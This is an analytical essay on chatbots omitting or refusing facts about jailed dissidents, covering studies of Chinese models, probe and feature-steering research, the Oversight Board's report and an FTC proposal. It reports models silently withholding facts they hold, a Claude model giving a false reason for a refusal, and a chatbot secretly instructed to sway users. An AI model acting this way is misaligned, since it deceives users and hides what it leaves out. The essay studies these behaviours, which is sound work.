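Grading is also easier than answering. A model may correctly mark "Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist" as false without being able to state when he went to prison. Accurate grading is evidence that a model has enough information to reject a falsehood, but not that it could write a fair biography.

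#### Limits of the 73%

The researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B often answered falsely, so the percentages don't estimate how much these models withhold about Chinese politics in general. Because a refusal scored 50 and a falsehood scored 0, the selection also favored subjects on which the model makes things up over those it consistently refuses to discuss. These choices don't undermine the comparison before and after training, which used the same 90 questions.

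The reference facts are a bigger concern because they are claims that GPT-4.1-mini, an American model, generated repeatedly and another American model accepted. An error or slant shared by the two models would therefore count as a fact. If GPT-4.1-mini had never learned something about Liu, no model could get credit for stating it. GPT-4.1-mini's 97.8% in the table is also partly circular, since the model was answering questions about its own claims.

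After honesty training, the smaller model still contradicted 20.2% of the reference facts and never mentioned 6.6%. It may still have been withholding these facts, or it may never have learned them.

### Reasoning that disappears from the answer

A model's reasoning can show what information it had just before it answered, but R1 often skips its reasoning on restricted questions. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara's *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* singles out 72 replies in which R1's reasoning contained keywords from the question but its answer contained none.

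The rate of such replies was highest for legal institutions, politics and history, and it was higher for specific events than for general issues. This pattern is consistent with a system that avoids particular incidents.

These replies are weak evidence that R1 had information about the subject, because the keywords came from the question. A model could repeat an activist's name in its reasoning without having any other information about her.

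To find out what else was missing from R1's answers, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. On specific events, the word for "fact" or "evidence" appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's answer 58 times, and "transparency" 52 times. On general issues, R1's answers used words such as "innovation" more often than V3's did. The researchers note that these words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

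The comparison has weaknesses. V3 is a different model working from a different text, so its reply would differ from R1's even without any restriction. V3 also has its own restrictions and might leave out facts that R1's reasoning contained. Most importantly, "transparency" and "evidence" are words for judging an event and don't describe what happened.

The Jimmy Lai transcript is only one case, but it is much better evidence of withheld facts, because the agent's reasoning listed specific details, such as the charges against him. The agent could search the web, though, so those details may have come from the headline and a search instead of the model's weights. A study that checked R1's reasoning for specific facts instead of keywords would answer the question more directly.

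### Signs of falsehood inside the model

Researchers with a copy of a model's weights can look for withheld knowledge without relying on what the model writes. They usually train a probe, a small program that recognises some property from the model's internal activity. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations. Half of these contained a statement that the model had reason to treat as false, usually because it contradicted something earlier in the conversation. They then applied the probes, without further training, to answers to the 90 questions that Casademunt and colleagues wrote.

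If a model had learned an official falsehood from its training data and had learned nothing that conflicted with it, such a probe should not react when the model repeats the falsehood. A reaction therefore suggests that the model has learned the truth, or at least information that casts doubt on what it wrote.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested five Qwen3.5 models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored how deceptive each answer was, and the researchers used only the answers with the highest and lowest scores. They report the probability that a probe scores a false answer higher than a truthful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every probe reached 0.98 or more on the five models with at least nine billion weights, but the probes reached only 0.61 to 0.80 on the smallest model, which has two billion.

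Chinese models may therefore internally represent many of their false answers on these subjects as false. The smallest model's result could mean that it had learned too little to contradict the official version. But the probes also did badly on that model in tests unrelated to politics, so their poor performance probably explains at least part of the difference.

Two features of the test make the near-perfect scores less impressive. The researchers left out the 81% to 92% of each model's answers that fell between the extremes, which presumably include many of the half-true, evasive replies that readers find hardest to judge. The truthful answers also came from only two to 22 of the 90 questions, depending on the model, so a probe could score well partly by detecting differences in topic.

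#### A feature found in Qwen but not in Llama

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for differences between models without deciding in advance which behaviour to test. They recorded the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both processed the same text. Then they trained a program to break this activity into features, recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable subject or behaviour. They reserved some features for Qwen, some for Llama and the rest for both.

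One of the features found only in Qwen concerned the Chinese government's positions. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers strengthened the feature, Qwen produced something like propaganda, and when they weakened it, Qwen answered more truthfully. Adjusting the feature had almost no effect on Llama. The same feature appeared every time the researchers repeated the training.

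Weakening a pattern of activity adds no facts to a model, so whatever was true in the new answer must have come from Qwen's existing weights. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not claim to know whether the feature came from deliberate training or from the training data, and Llama may represent the same idea in another form. They also found, less consistently, a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama but not in Qwen.

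A similar Chinese government feature appeared in a DeepSeek model, but this is only partly independent confirmation because DeepSeek built the model from a version of Qwen3-8B.

#### Recognising a subject is not the same as knowing about it

Frank (2026) shows in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* that probe results can easily mislead. His probes distinguished politically sensitive questions from others with 100% accuracy in all nine models he tested. But they did equally well at separating food questions from technology questions, and even at separating questions he had labelled at random. With only 48 questions and thousands of numbers describing each one, a probe can nearly always find some difference between the groups.

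Tests on new subjects are more informative. When Frank trained a probe on five sensitive subjects and tested it on a sixth, the probe was right at least 93.8% of the time in each of eight models, against about 50% with random labels. The models seem to have a general representation of political sensitivity. But a model could represent a question about a jailed lawyer as sensitive without containing any facts about the lawyer.

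Frank then removed the signal for political sensitivity from the internal activity of four models. He argues that the models have the knowledge and that training only governs how they express it, but his results don't support so strong a claim. Across three of the models combined, the number of accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32.

In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, removing the signal made the model answer about the wrong events. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and only 1% of its 96 replies were accurate. Frank attributes this to the model storing its facts about the event close to the signal that marks it as sensitive, so that removing the signal damages the facts. Jiralerspong and Bricken got a more truthful answer about Tiananmen from the same model by adjusting its activity in another way. A failed attempt to recover a fact is therefore poor evidence that the model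 lacks it.

### Facts that a model never learned

If a developer deleted every page mentioning an activist before training a model, the model's weights would contain no record of the date of her arrest, and neither rewording the prompt nor training the model to be honest could recover it. The model might infer that she had been imprisoned if a question described her as a dissident, but it could not supply the prison, the charge or the length of her sentence. Those details would have to come from a search, the user or new training data.

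Such a model would be honest in replying that it has no information about her. There might still be censorship if the developer deleted the pages to satisfy an authority. A test that finds missing knowledge therefore doesn't show whether someone restricted that knowledge.

A developer would seldom manage to delete every mention of a famous person from its training data. Liu Xiaobo's name appears in lists of Nobel laureates, in encyclopedias in many languages and in articles about other dissidents. For someone whose case drew two short reports from a human rights group, removing those two pages might be enough. The same gap could arise without deletion if the developer had never collected those pages.

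A model may also hold a fact but fail to recall it, for reasons unrelated to politics. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that recall limits their accuracy more than storage does. Letting a model reason before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts it held but could not give directly, and helped most with hard cases such as rarely mentioned facts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier research, that models recall popular facts better than obscure ones.

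### Testing a little-known dissident

Withheld knowledge is especially hard to tell from missing knowledge when a dissident is obscure, because models recall obscure people poorly. If a chatbot gives no facts about a lawyer from a provincial Chinese city who served four years in prison, the model may have learned to avoid discussing her, its training data may never have mentioned her, or it may hold a few facts that it can't retrieve.

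As with the small-town activist and the football coach, testers need a comparison with equally obscure people of no political importance, in this case other lawyers from the same city. Testers can roughly estimate how much the model could have read about each person by counting the pages about them in a public web archive, separately for each language.

Testers with a downloaded copy of the model can then check whether it contains facts that it leaves out of its answers. They can write down ten details of the lawyer's life, such as the year of her trial and the name of the court, and pair each with three equally plausible false versions. A model with no information about her should rank the true version first two or three times out of ten. The chance of it doing so eight or more times by luck is about one in 2,400. Testers should run the same test on the other lawyers. The table shows how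 they might interpret the results.

| The dissident | Equally obscure people | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Not recalled, not recognised | Not recalled, not recognised | Missing knowledge |
| Not recalled, but recognised | Not recalled, but recognised | Poor recall |
| Not recalled, but recognised | Recalled and recognised | Withheld knowledge |
| Not recalled, not recognised | Recalled and recognised | Gap in the training data, or a restriction that also affects recognition |

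The last row is the hardest to interpret. Asking in another language can help, because the restriction may be weaker in that language. According to Frank, GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 of his sensitive questions accurately in English but refused three of 16 in Chinese. A model that gives the lawyer's sentence correctly in any language has the information, but one that fails in every language tested may still have it.

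A reply that covers the lawyer's education and early cases but stops before her arrest suggests withholding more strongly than one that contains nothing about her, especially if the same few sources reported all of these facts.

None of the studies in this section tests withheld knowledge person by person. Casademunt and colleagues come closest, but their recovery rates combine all 12 subjects, and the three people among them are world-famous. The 73% rate therefore can't be applied to a provincial lawyer, whose life may hardly appear in the model's training data. The 500 detained people whom Ahmed and colleagues asked chatbots about would be a good group to test. They presumably range from well known to obscure, so a tester could see how obscure a person must be before a model lacks the knowledge rather than withholding it.

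## Restrictions the user can see

When Google's AI Mode would not name the winner of the 2020 election, users could see that an answer was missing but not who had withheld it or why. When a service discloses a restriction, users learn that it is withholding something, who decided to withhold it, and under what rule. In the Oversight Board's study, Llama 4 Maverick frequently replied "I can't help with that", which shows only that something is being withheld. If a chatbot leaves a prison sentence out of a biography without saying so, users get none of this information.

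### Two chatbots and a jailed journalist

In a hypothetical case, a journalist is serving six years in prison for reporting on a minister's finances. A reader who has never heard of her asks two chatbots who she is. The first replies that it is not allowed to discuss her in the reader's country, and names the court and the security law behind the ban. The second gives four accurate paragraphs about her degree, her newspaper and her prizes, but doesn't mention her arrest.

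The first reader gets no biography of the journalist, but learns that a court wants to suppress information about her and so has a reason to look elsewhere. The second reader gets more facts but knows less about what matters most. They will probably assume that she is still working, and nothing in the reply prompts them to check.

The advantage of the refusal depends on how many people look elsewhere. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cites a figure that users accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time, which Sayyed (2026) discusses in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. If that held here, fewer than ten of every 100 people who read the biography would find out about the arrest. More people would find out after a refusal if at least ten of every 100 who received one searched for her and found the news. The figure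 comes from a magazine article about AI users in general, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

The incomplete biography is sometimes more useful than the refusal. A reader who already knows about the arrest and wants to know where she studied learns nothing from the refusal. Someone whose government blocks foreign news sites may have nowhere else to look, in which case four incomplete paragraphs are better than none. A badly worded notice can also mislead. If the first chatbot calls her "illegal content", readers may conclude that she is a criminal. If similar notices appear on thousands of harmless questions, readers will stop paying attention to them.

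A third chatbot could do better than either by giving the biography, saying that it has left out a criminal case, and naming who ordered the omission and under which law.

### What search engines and social media have tried

When Google opened a censored search engine for mainland China in 2006, it told users on the results page when it had removed results under local law. It did not tell them which pages were missing or who had asked for their removal.

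Social media companies later developed more precise methods. The Oversight Board describes how they block a post only in the country whose law forbids it. The Board advised Meta to tell users when it had removed their content because of a government request. Meta began doing so in 2024 and published evidence that the notices were reaching people. Meta, Google and X publish information about the requests they receive from governments.

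The Board asked Meta to count requests that cite national law separately from those that cite Meta's own rules. Officials can report a post as a breach of the platform's rules without citing any law, and its removal then looks like ordinary moderation. A government could likewise ask a chatbot company to treat a dissident as a "safety" issue.

These methods fit chatbots imperfectly. A platform that removes a post can notify its author, who can then appeal, but there is no author to notify when a chatbot leaves a sentence out of a biography. Counting requests is also less informative, because a single request to a developer before training could affect every later answer about a person. A useful report would have to describe what the developer changed and in which layer of the system.

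Asare-Kyei (2026) reports in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that the Board, of which she is a member, filed freedom of information requests in five countries about official pressure on AI companies. The authorities declined all of them. This leaves company disclosures as the main way to find out about such pressure, though the refusals aren't evidence that the authorities applied any.

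### What each design costs

A company that has to obey a law against insulting the King of Thailand must decide where to apply it. If it blocks only users in Thailand, everyone else can still criticise him, but the company needs to know where each user is. Blocking everyone avoids that need but extends Thai law to protesters in Australia, which the Board calls "censorship-by-proxy". Local blocking also needs a notice, or users won't realise that people abroad are getting a different answer, as happened with AI Mode.

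A restriction that exists only because of one country's law is better placed in a service filter than trained into the model's weights. An operator can switch on a filter for one country, remove it when the law changes, and have it display the rule that triggered it. Filters are crude, though. Moonshot's blocked requests in a guessing game. A trained restriction can take more account of context, but the Board warns that business customers may find it hard to override, and a developer that publishes its weights can't confine it to one country.

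A specific notice lets readers judge and challenge the rule. It may also draw attention to the person, anger the government or break a secret court order. If the order is secret, the company can still say that a legal restriction applies and that it isn't allowed to identify the restriction. A vague notice carries less risk for the company, but readers can't tell whether the cause is a court order, a copyright rule or a technical fault.

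Finally, the company can refuse to answer the whole question or only the unlawful part. A complete refusal is simple and nobody will mistake it for a full answer, but it withholds lawful facts. If a court bans reports about a journalist's trial, a chatbot can still lawfully discuss her books and give her date of birth. A partial answer can include these facts, but the system must reliably identify the forbidden part and tell the user that something was left out, because otherwise the answer is an omission.

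### Who should write the notice

The model may be a poor choice to explain a restriction to the user, because it can give a plausible reason for a refusal without having any information about the rule or filter that caused it.

In the Board's study, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president and explained, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." It wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump, so users who believed this explanation would have been misled.

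People who know the rule should therefore write the notice in advance, and software should display it when the rule takes effect. This is easy for a filter, which can record what triggered it. An operator can publish its system prompt. Restrictions in the weights are harder, because the model contains no list of rules. A developer can use a separate program to recognise refusals on subjects it trained the model to avoid. But if the model learned a restriction by accident, the developer can honestly say only that the model declined and that it doesn't know why.

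A model's stated reason can still be worth investigating, as the case of Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump showed.

### The Oversight Board's recommendations

The Board wants AI companies to publish how they respond to government requests that affect their models, from training to release and afterwards. It also wants them to publish a policy for handling demands that conflict with international human rights law. It says companies should check at every stage whether their models have unintentionally learned restrictive speech laws, and correct any that have. It also says they should describe how they approach safety in standard documents for the businesses and governments that build on the models.

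The Board recommends showing users a clear notice that identifies the restriction and the country it comes from. Its report is inconsistent about when this notice should appear. The summary includes restrictions that result from company policy or informal government pressure, while the closing chapter mentions only legal restrictions. Google's limits on election questions were company policy, so under the closing chapter's version Gemini's users would have received no explanation of them.

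In the wider version, the Board wants a notice when a policy has "influenced" an answer, but a developer's choices influence every answer. A company that took this literally would put a notice on every answer, and users would soon ignore the notices. A workable rule would need a threshold, such as requiring a notice only when a policy removes a fact that the model would otherwise have given.

AI companies are free to ignore the Board's recommendations. The Board can make binding decisions only about individual pieces of content on Meta's platforms. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) describes it as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust and competes with the other companies in the study. The Board says that it commissioned an outside review and that Meta had no role in the research.

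### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Both companies publish rules for their models' behaviour that favour open refusal over silent omission. Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding counted as a form of lying. Those editions also told the model to take an objective point of view. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. It also asks Claude not to give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending otherwise.

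By these standards, the biography without the arrest would fail if the model had the fact and withheld it. But Anthropic's rule guarantees only that the user learns Claude won't help, while full disclosure would also include who decided this and under what rule.

Anthropic also states that it trains Claude to be "politically even-handed". In the Board's study, Claude models often declined to give an opinion about a government and offered facts or several points of view. That is a reasonable response to a question about whether to support a party, but not to a question about whether a journalist is in prison.

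The main criticism of such rules is that publishing them doesn't ensure that models follow them. Claude's uneven refusals to write flyers are hard to reconcile with even-handedness. A deeper objection is that no neutral version of a model exists. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American digital rights groups, point out that post-training always involves human choices about which answers are better. They cite researchers who argue that even a broad, representative group of human raters is likely to pass on the assumptions of its own society. This is a good reason to distrust a general promise of objectivity, but it applies less to a specific promise not to leave out convictions, because outsiders can check whether that promise is kept.

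### The FTC's proposal on ideological distortion

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat some undisclosed steering of AI answers as consumer deception. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's view that AI companies have led users to expect faithful and accurate answers. A company that deliberately steers answers towards a goal that users did not choose and would not expect may therefore violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Errors caused by technical limits do not count. A company can protect itself by disclosing its aims prominently, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

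The proposal's examples include changing answers in response to political or public pressure, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The biography without the arrest could therefore be deceptive if a developer had trained its model to leave it out to please a government. The refusal that named the court and the law would probably not count as deceptive. An omission that a model had learned by accident from state media would probably not count either, because the proposal targets intentional design.

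However, the proposal mainly concerns other things, such as "equity", "historical injustices" and a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. President Trump had ordered the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs".

Sayyed agrees that companies should disclose hidden objectives, but objects that the FTC applies this principle selectively. The agency's examples of distortion all concern left-leaning aims, while a footnote exempts some safety refusals without analysing whether they deceive anyone. He argues that a user whom a chatbot silently turns away for safety reasons has also been steered away from what they wanted. He would limit the policy to verifiable facts, such as whether a system avoided specified data. Regulators could then examine a hidden rule against mentioning a prison sentence, but not whether an essay on Taiwan was balanced.

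Other critics want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Public Knowledge and its partners argue that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They compare it to ordering newspapers to carry a disclaimer if an agency thinks ideology has distorted their reporting, and warn that a later administration could use the same power over answers on vaccines or the climate. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) makes a similar constitutional objection from outside the digital rights movement. National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that removing bias from a system deceives its users.

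The digital rights groups would prefer companies to disclose plain facts, such as their training data sources and system prompts. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. Requiring this would have exposed Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump without anyone having to decide whether it was ideological. But it would not reveal filters or restrictions in a model's weights, which account for most of the known restrictions on information about dissidents.

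The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version. If it does, the policy statement would describe how the agency intends to enforce the law but would have no legal force of its own.

### Privacy, defamation and safety

A chatbot has good reason to withhold a private person's home address, a baseless accusation or the whereabouts of an activist in hiding. But a precise notice can give away what it is meant to protect. For example, "I can't tell you where she is hiding" reveals that she is in hiding. A rule that covers everyone, such as "This service doesn't give anyone's current location," avoids this.

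Google faced a similar problem when Europeans gained the right to have some results removed from searches for their names. It shows a notice about possible removals on searches for most names, so the notice doesn't reveal who has requested a removal. Readers learn very little from it. That vagueness is acceptable for protecting private facts, but not for hiding what officials do in office.

Limits meant to prevent defamation should block the false claim without blocking the person's name. ChatGPT's block on the name of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor falsely linked to bribery, also stopped it from giving true information about him. A better notice might read, "This service doesn't repeat accusations that it can't support with a reliable source." The chatbot could still describe his career and his part in exposing the bribery.

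A notice should name the law behind a restriction, because a single word such as "defamation" doesn't explain enough. Defamation is a crime in 160 countries, according to a UNESCO figure that the Board cites, and some of these laws protect rulers from insult. The developer should also check that its privacy rule protects a dissident's address as well as a minister's, and that it doesn't hide arrests, verdicts or official decisions.

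### A paired-prompt test for developers

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot is less open about journalists jailed in Country A than about those jailed elsewhere. It compiles 200 pairs, each matching a journalist jailed in Country A with one jailed in another country for a similar term, in a similar year and with similar web coverage. The developer gives the chatbot each name once, in a new conversation, and asks "Who is this person?"

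Two people then label every reply independently. A reply has an unexplained gap if it neither mentions the imprisonment nor states who is withholding information and under what rule, so a vague refusal counts as one. The results below are invented.

| Replies with an unexplained gap | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both journalists | 16 |
| Only the journalist jailed in Country A | 40 |
| Only the journalist jailed elsewhere | 12 |
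| Neither journalist | 132 |
| Total | 200 |

The chatbot left an unexplained gap for 56 of the 200 journalists jailed in Country A (28%) and 28 of the 200 jailed elsewhere (14%), a difference of 14 percentage points. In 40 of the 200 pairs, it left a gap only for the journalist jailed in Country A, and in 12 only for the one jailed elsewhere. The remaining pairs had the same result for both journalists and cancel out, so the difference is (40 − 12) / 200 = 0.14.

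The standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary from one sample of pairs to another, is

√(40 + 12 − (40 − 12)² / 200) / 200 = √48.08 / 200 ≈ 0.035.

Multiplying the unrounded figure by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 6.8 points. The difference is therefore plausibly between about 7 and 21 points, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it. With only 20 pairs in the same proportions, the margin would be about 21 points and the range would include zero. Asking about those 20 pairs ten times each would show more precisely how the chatbot treats those 40 people, but would add little information about other journalists.

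The developer should also check whether the notices are true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chatbot declined to discuss 30 of the journalists jailed in Country A and two of those jailed elsewhere, each time citing a company rule against discussing criminal convictions. None of these 32 replies counts as an unexplained gap. But everyone in the test has a conviction, so a rule that worked as described would affect both groups about equally. The developer would need to find out what was triggering the refusals and correct the notice.

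## Whether this amounts to erasure

Such a test measures how often a developer's chatbot leaves out an imprisonment, but not whether anyone remains unaware of it as a result. "Erasure" is a stronger word than "gap" because it suggests that a fact or a person has disappeared, which can mean from any of three places.

A fact disappears from the model if a developer removes it from the training data or the weights. A chatbot can also leave a fact out of its answer, whether or not the model has learned it. The fact disappears from public knowledge if people who would otherwise have learned it never do.

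If a library keeps a dissident's biography on its shelves but removes the card from its catalogue, a reader who looks up the dissident's name will find nothing. Whether the town has forgotten the dissident depends on how many people use the catalogue, whether they notice the missing entry, and whether they browse the shelves or try the bookshop next door.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that several Chinese models sometimes answer correctly about subjects they usually avoid, so they seem to retain the information. A model may never have learned about an obscure provincial lawyer, however. A fluent biography that stops before the person's arrest looks complete, so readers have no reason to ask further, as they might if they had found nothing.

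### An argument in five premises

The claim that chatbots erase people from public knowledge depends on five premises:

1. The fact is salient.
2. The chatbot regularly fails to give it when asked.
3. The reader is not told that anything is missing.
4. The reader does not look elsewhere.
5. Enough readers depend on such chatbots.

All but the first are matters of degree, and their effects multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people look up a jailed journalist, and 200 of them ask a chatbot that silently leaves out the arrest in 60% of its replies, so 120 get an incomplete biography. If 90% of those 120 look no further and everyone else learns of the arrest, 108 people, or about 11% of the 1,000, will not know that she is in prison. If 800 ask the chatbot instead, and it omits the arrest at the same rate, the number rises to 432, or 43%.

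The first premise is the easiest to defend. People who compile lists of salient facts bring their own politics to the task. That is a serious objection when the fact is a disputed accusation against a minister, but a weak one when the fact is a six-year prison sentence that is the main reason the subject is known.

### How regular the failures are

Some models, such as DeepSeek's R1, restrict nearly every answer on certain subjects. Others, such as Qwen3-32B, give a fact in some answers but not in others, so only some readers see it.

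It also matters whether a model refuses or omits. Noels and colleagues found that models typically did one or the other, and rarely both. A model that mostly refuses satisfies the second premise but weakens the third, since its readers can see that they have no answer. The argument fits a model like Wenxiaoyan, which seldom refused but omitted a lot, much better than one that refuses whenever someone mentions Liu Xiaobo.

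The main weakness of this premise is that there is little evidence about the cases most important to the argument. The only large count of omissions about political figures covers famous people and models from 2024, and nobody appears to have tested current chatbots on a large set of individual jailed journalists. The premise holds for certain models on certain subjects, mostly Chinese ones, but the evidence doesn't support extending it to chatbots in general.

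### Readers who are not told

Qiu and colleagues suggest in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* that quietly reshaping an answer may be more effective than refusing, and harder to detect, because the chatbot still appears responsive. This is a conjecture, since they did not study readers. The best-known evidence on what happens when people can see a restriction comes from social media.

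On 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. In a 2018 study, the political scientists Will Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that the number of people posting to Instagram from mainland China fell by only about half. Those who kept posting needed a virtual private network (VPN), software that gets around the block, and one VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th place to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. People with a VPN could also reach sites that the government had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts in the researchers' mainland sample jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block, and some of the new users soon posted about the protests.

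In an interview with Stanford CIS, Roberts said that visible censorship signals that a government is hiding something and can draw people towards the banned material. If so, an open refusal should prompt some readers to search for the missing information, while a silent omission should not.

The Instagram study supports this less directly than it first appears to. Hobbs and Roberts stress that the block did not make people more interested in Instagram. Its users wanted to keep up a habit and came across political material by accident. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a journalist the reader has never heard of does not interrupt a habit. A closer match is a small episode in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019), an experiment with students in Beijing. When some of the students realised in April 2016 that the authorities had blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of China's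 leaders, they spent significantly more time reading it.

Neither study involved chatbots. Two from 2026 did, and both tested warnings given before a conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a general warning made participants harder for a model to influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a model persuaded participants less when they had read that it might be politically biased. That model was meant to correct misconceptions, so the warning made people less willing to accept a correction. A general caution about biased chatbots could also make readers less willing to believe an accurate account of a dissident's trial, which is a reason to prefer notices about the particular fact that is missing.

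Readers' distrust of chatbots may not make a notice unnecessary, because a wrong statement is much easier to spot than an absent one. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they at least sometimes see information they think is inaccurate. A reader can doubt a claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist but has nothing to doubt in an answer that covers only his literary criticism. People can also live with a far larger restriction without noticing it. *Censorship in China*, a South China Morning Post review of Roberts's work, reports that most Chinese internet users don't know that the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, exists.

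#### An experiment with hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, one group's version had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point on a yes-or-no vote. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against the user's view moved them by 0.36 standard deviations.

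Hidden influence was therefore weak, partly because the policy seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economic subjects, 40% of the treated group never saw it mentioned. Users also noticed a difference, rating the chatbot as slightly more biased and being less willing to recommend it.

This result is a reason to doubt that a silent bias must be a powerful one. But an omission works differently from an inserted argument. It happens when a user asks about the person, so the chatbot doesn't have to find an opportunity for it, and it adds no sentence that could make the user suspicious. Velez and colleagues also measured opinions about a policy, whereas the argument for erasure concerns whether people know a fact. A user could fail to learn that a journalist is in prison without changing any political opinion.

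### Readers who do not look elsewhere

The fourth premise draws mainly on Roberts's work. ChinaFile's *Censored*, a publisher's summary of her 2018 book, describes her finding that censorship can be very effective even when it is easy to get around. In a talk covered by Stanford FSI's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, she compared this kind of censorship to a tax on information. It creates small inconveniences that people can easily explain away, and most people don't bother to overcome them. A chatbot's omission creates a similar inconvenience, because to find the missing fact, the reader has to suspect that there is one, think of a second question and open some pages.

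#### Free access in Beijing

Chen and Yang tested how much this cost matters by removing it. In November 2015, they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, 331 of whom already used tools to get past the firewall. They gave about two thirds of the other 1,476, chosen at random, 18 months of free access to the uncensored internet through a fast and reliable service that normally cost $25 a month.

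They also picked about two thirds of the students, again at random, and encouraged them to read foreign news for four months. For the first two months, these students received newsletters about which foreign outlets existed and how differently the outlets covered sensitive events. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 on each of four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

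A 2018 draft by Chen and Yang reports that only 55% of the students who received access to the uncensored service without encouragement activated it. They weren't simply ignoring their messages, because 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video site activated it within a week. Fewer than 5% of the uncensored service's active users regularly read foreign news sites.

The quizzes increased reading, while the newsletters had little effect. After the payments ended, encouraged students still spent about 3.4 minutes a week longer on the *New York Times* site than those with access alone. This is a small difference, but paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes a week. About 23% of the encouraged students paid to keep their access when the experiment ended. The encouraged students also learned more about censored events and became more sceptical of the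 government.

Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news. Fear probably doesn't explain their reluctance, since small payments overcame it. The result strongly supports the fourth premise, but it is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the third. Students could infer from the newsletters that domestic news was leaving things out, and most of them still didn't go and look. A notice on a chatbot's reply may therefore be necessary but not enough.

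The students' knowledge didn't spread far either. When one student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. So if a chatbot gives a fact to only half its readers, we can't count on them to inform the rest.

#### From foreign news to a chatbot's biography

The students in Beijing had not asked a question that the foreign newspapers could answer, whereas someone who types a journalist's name into a chatbot already wants to know who she is. That person might check a second source out of interest, but might also stop because the chatbot appears to have answered the question. The students were also at two universities, one of them top-ranked, so their habits may not be typical even of China.

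Few chatbot users seem to look beyond the answer they get. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* cites the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, which found that only 4% of active users regularly click through to original sources. Readers who don't click may still look elsewhere by opening a new tab, or may already know the story.

However, another Pew report, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026), found that seven in ten American adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or find out whether it is true. This is the best evidence against the fourth premise. But people usually check a claim they have seen, and an omission gives them no claim to check. The search may also return another machine-written summary. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*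 (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of American adults reported seeing such summaries at least sometimes. A summary from a different company may well include the arrest, so people could still find what a chatbot left out, though less reliably.

One recent experiment suggests that people who know least about a subject are most at risk of being misled. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) gave participants AI search answers slanted for or against ranked-choice voting, a little-known way of counting votes. The slant strongly affected participants' attitudes, though less among those who had already heard of the system. By the same logic, a reader who knows why Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Prize can correct a bad biography of him, but not one of a provincial lawyer they have never heard of.

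No published study appears to have measured whether people who receive an incomplete biography go on to find the missing fact. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by randomly giving readers a full biography, an open refusal or a biography without the arrest, letting them browse freely, and asking a week later what had happened to the person.

### How many people depend on these chatbots

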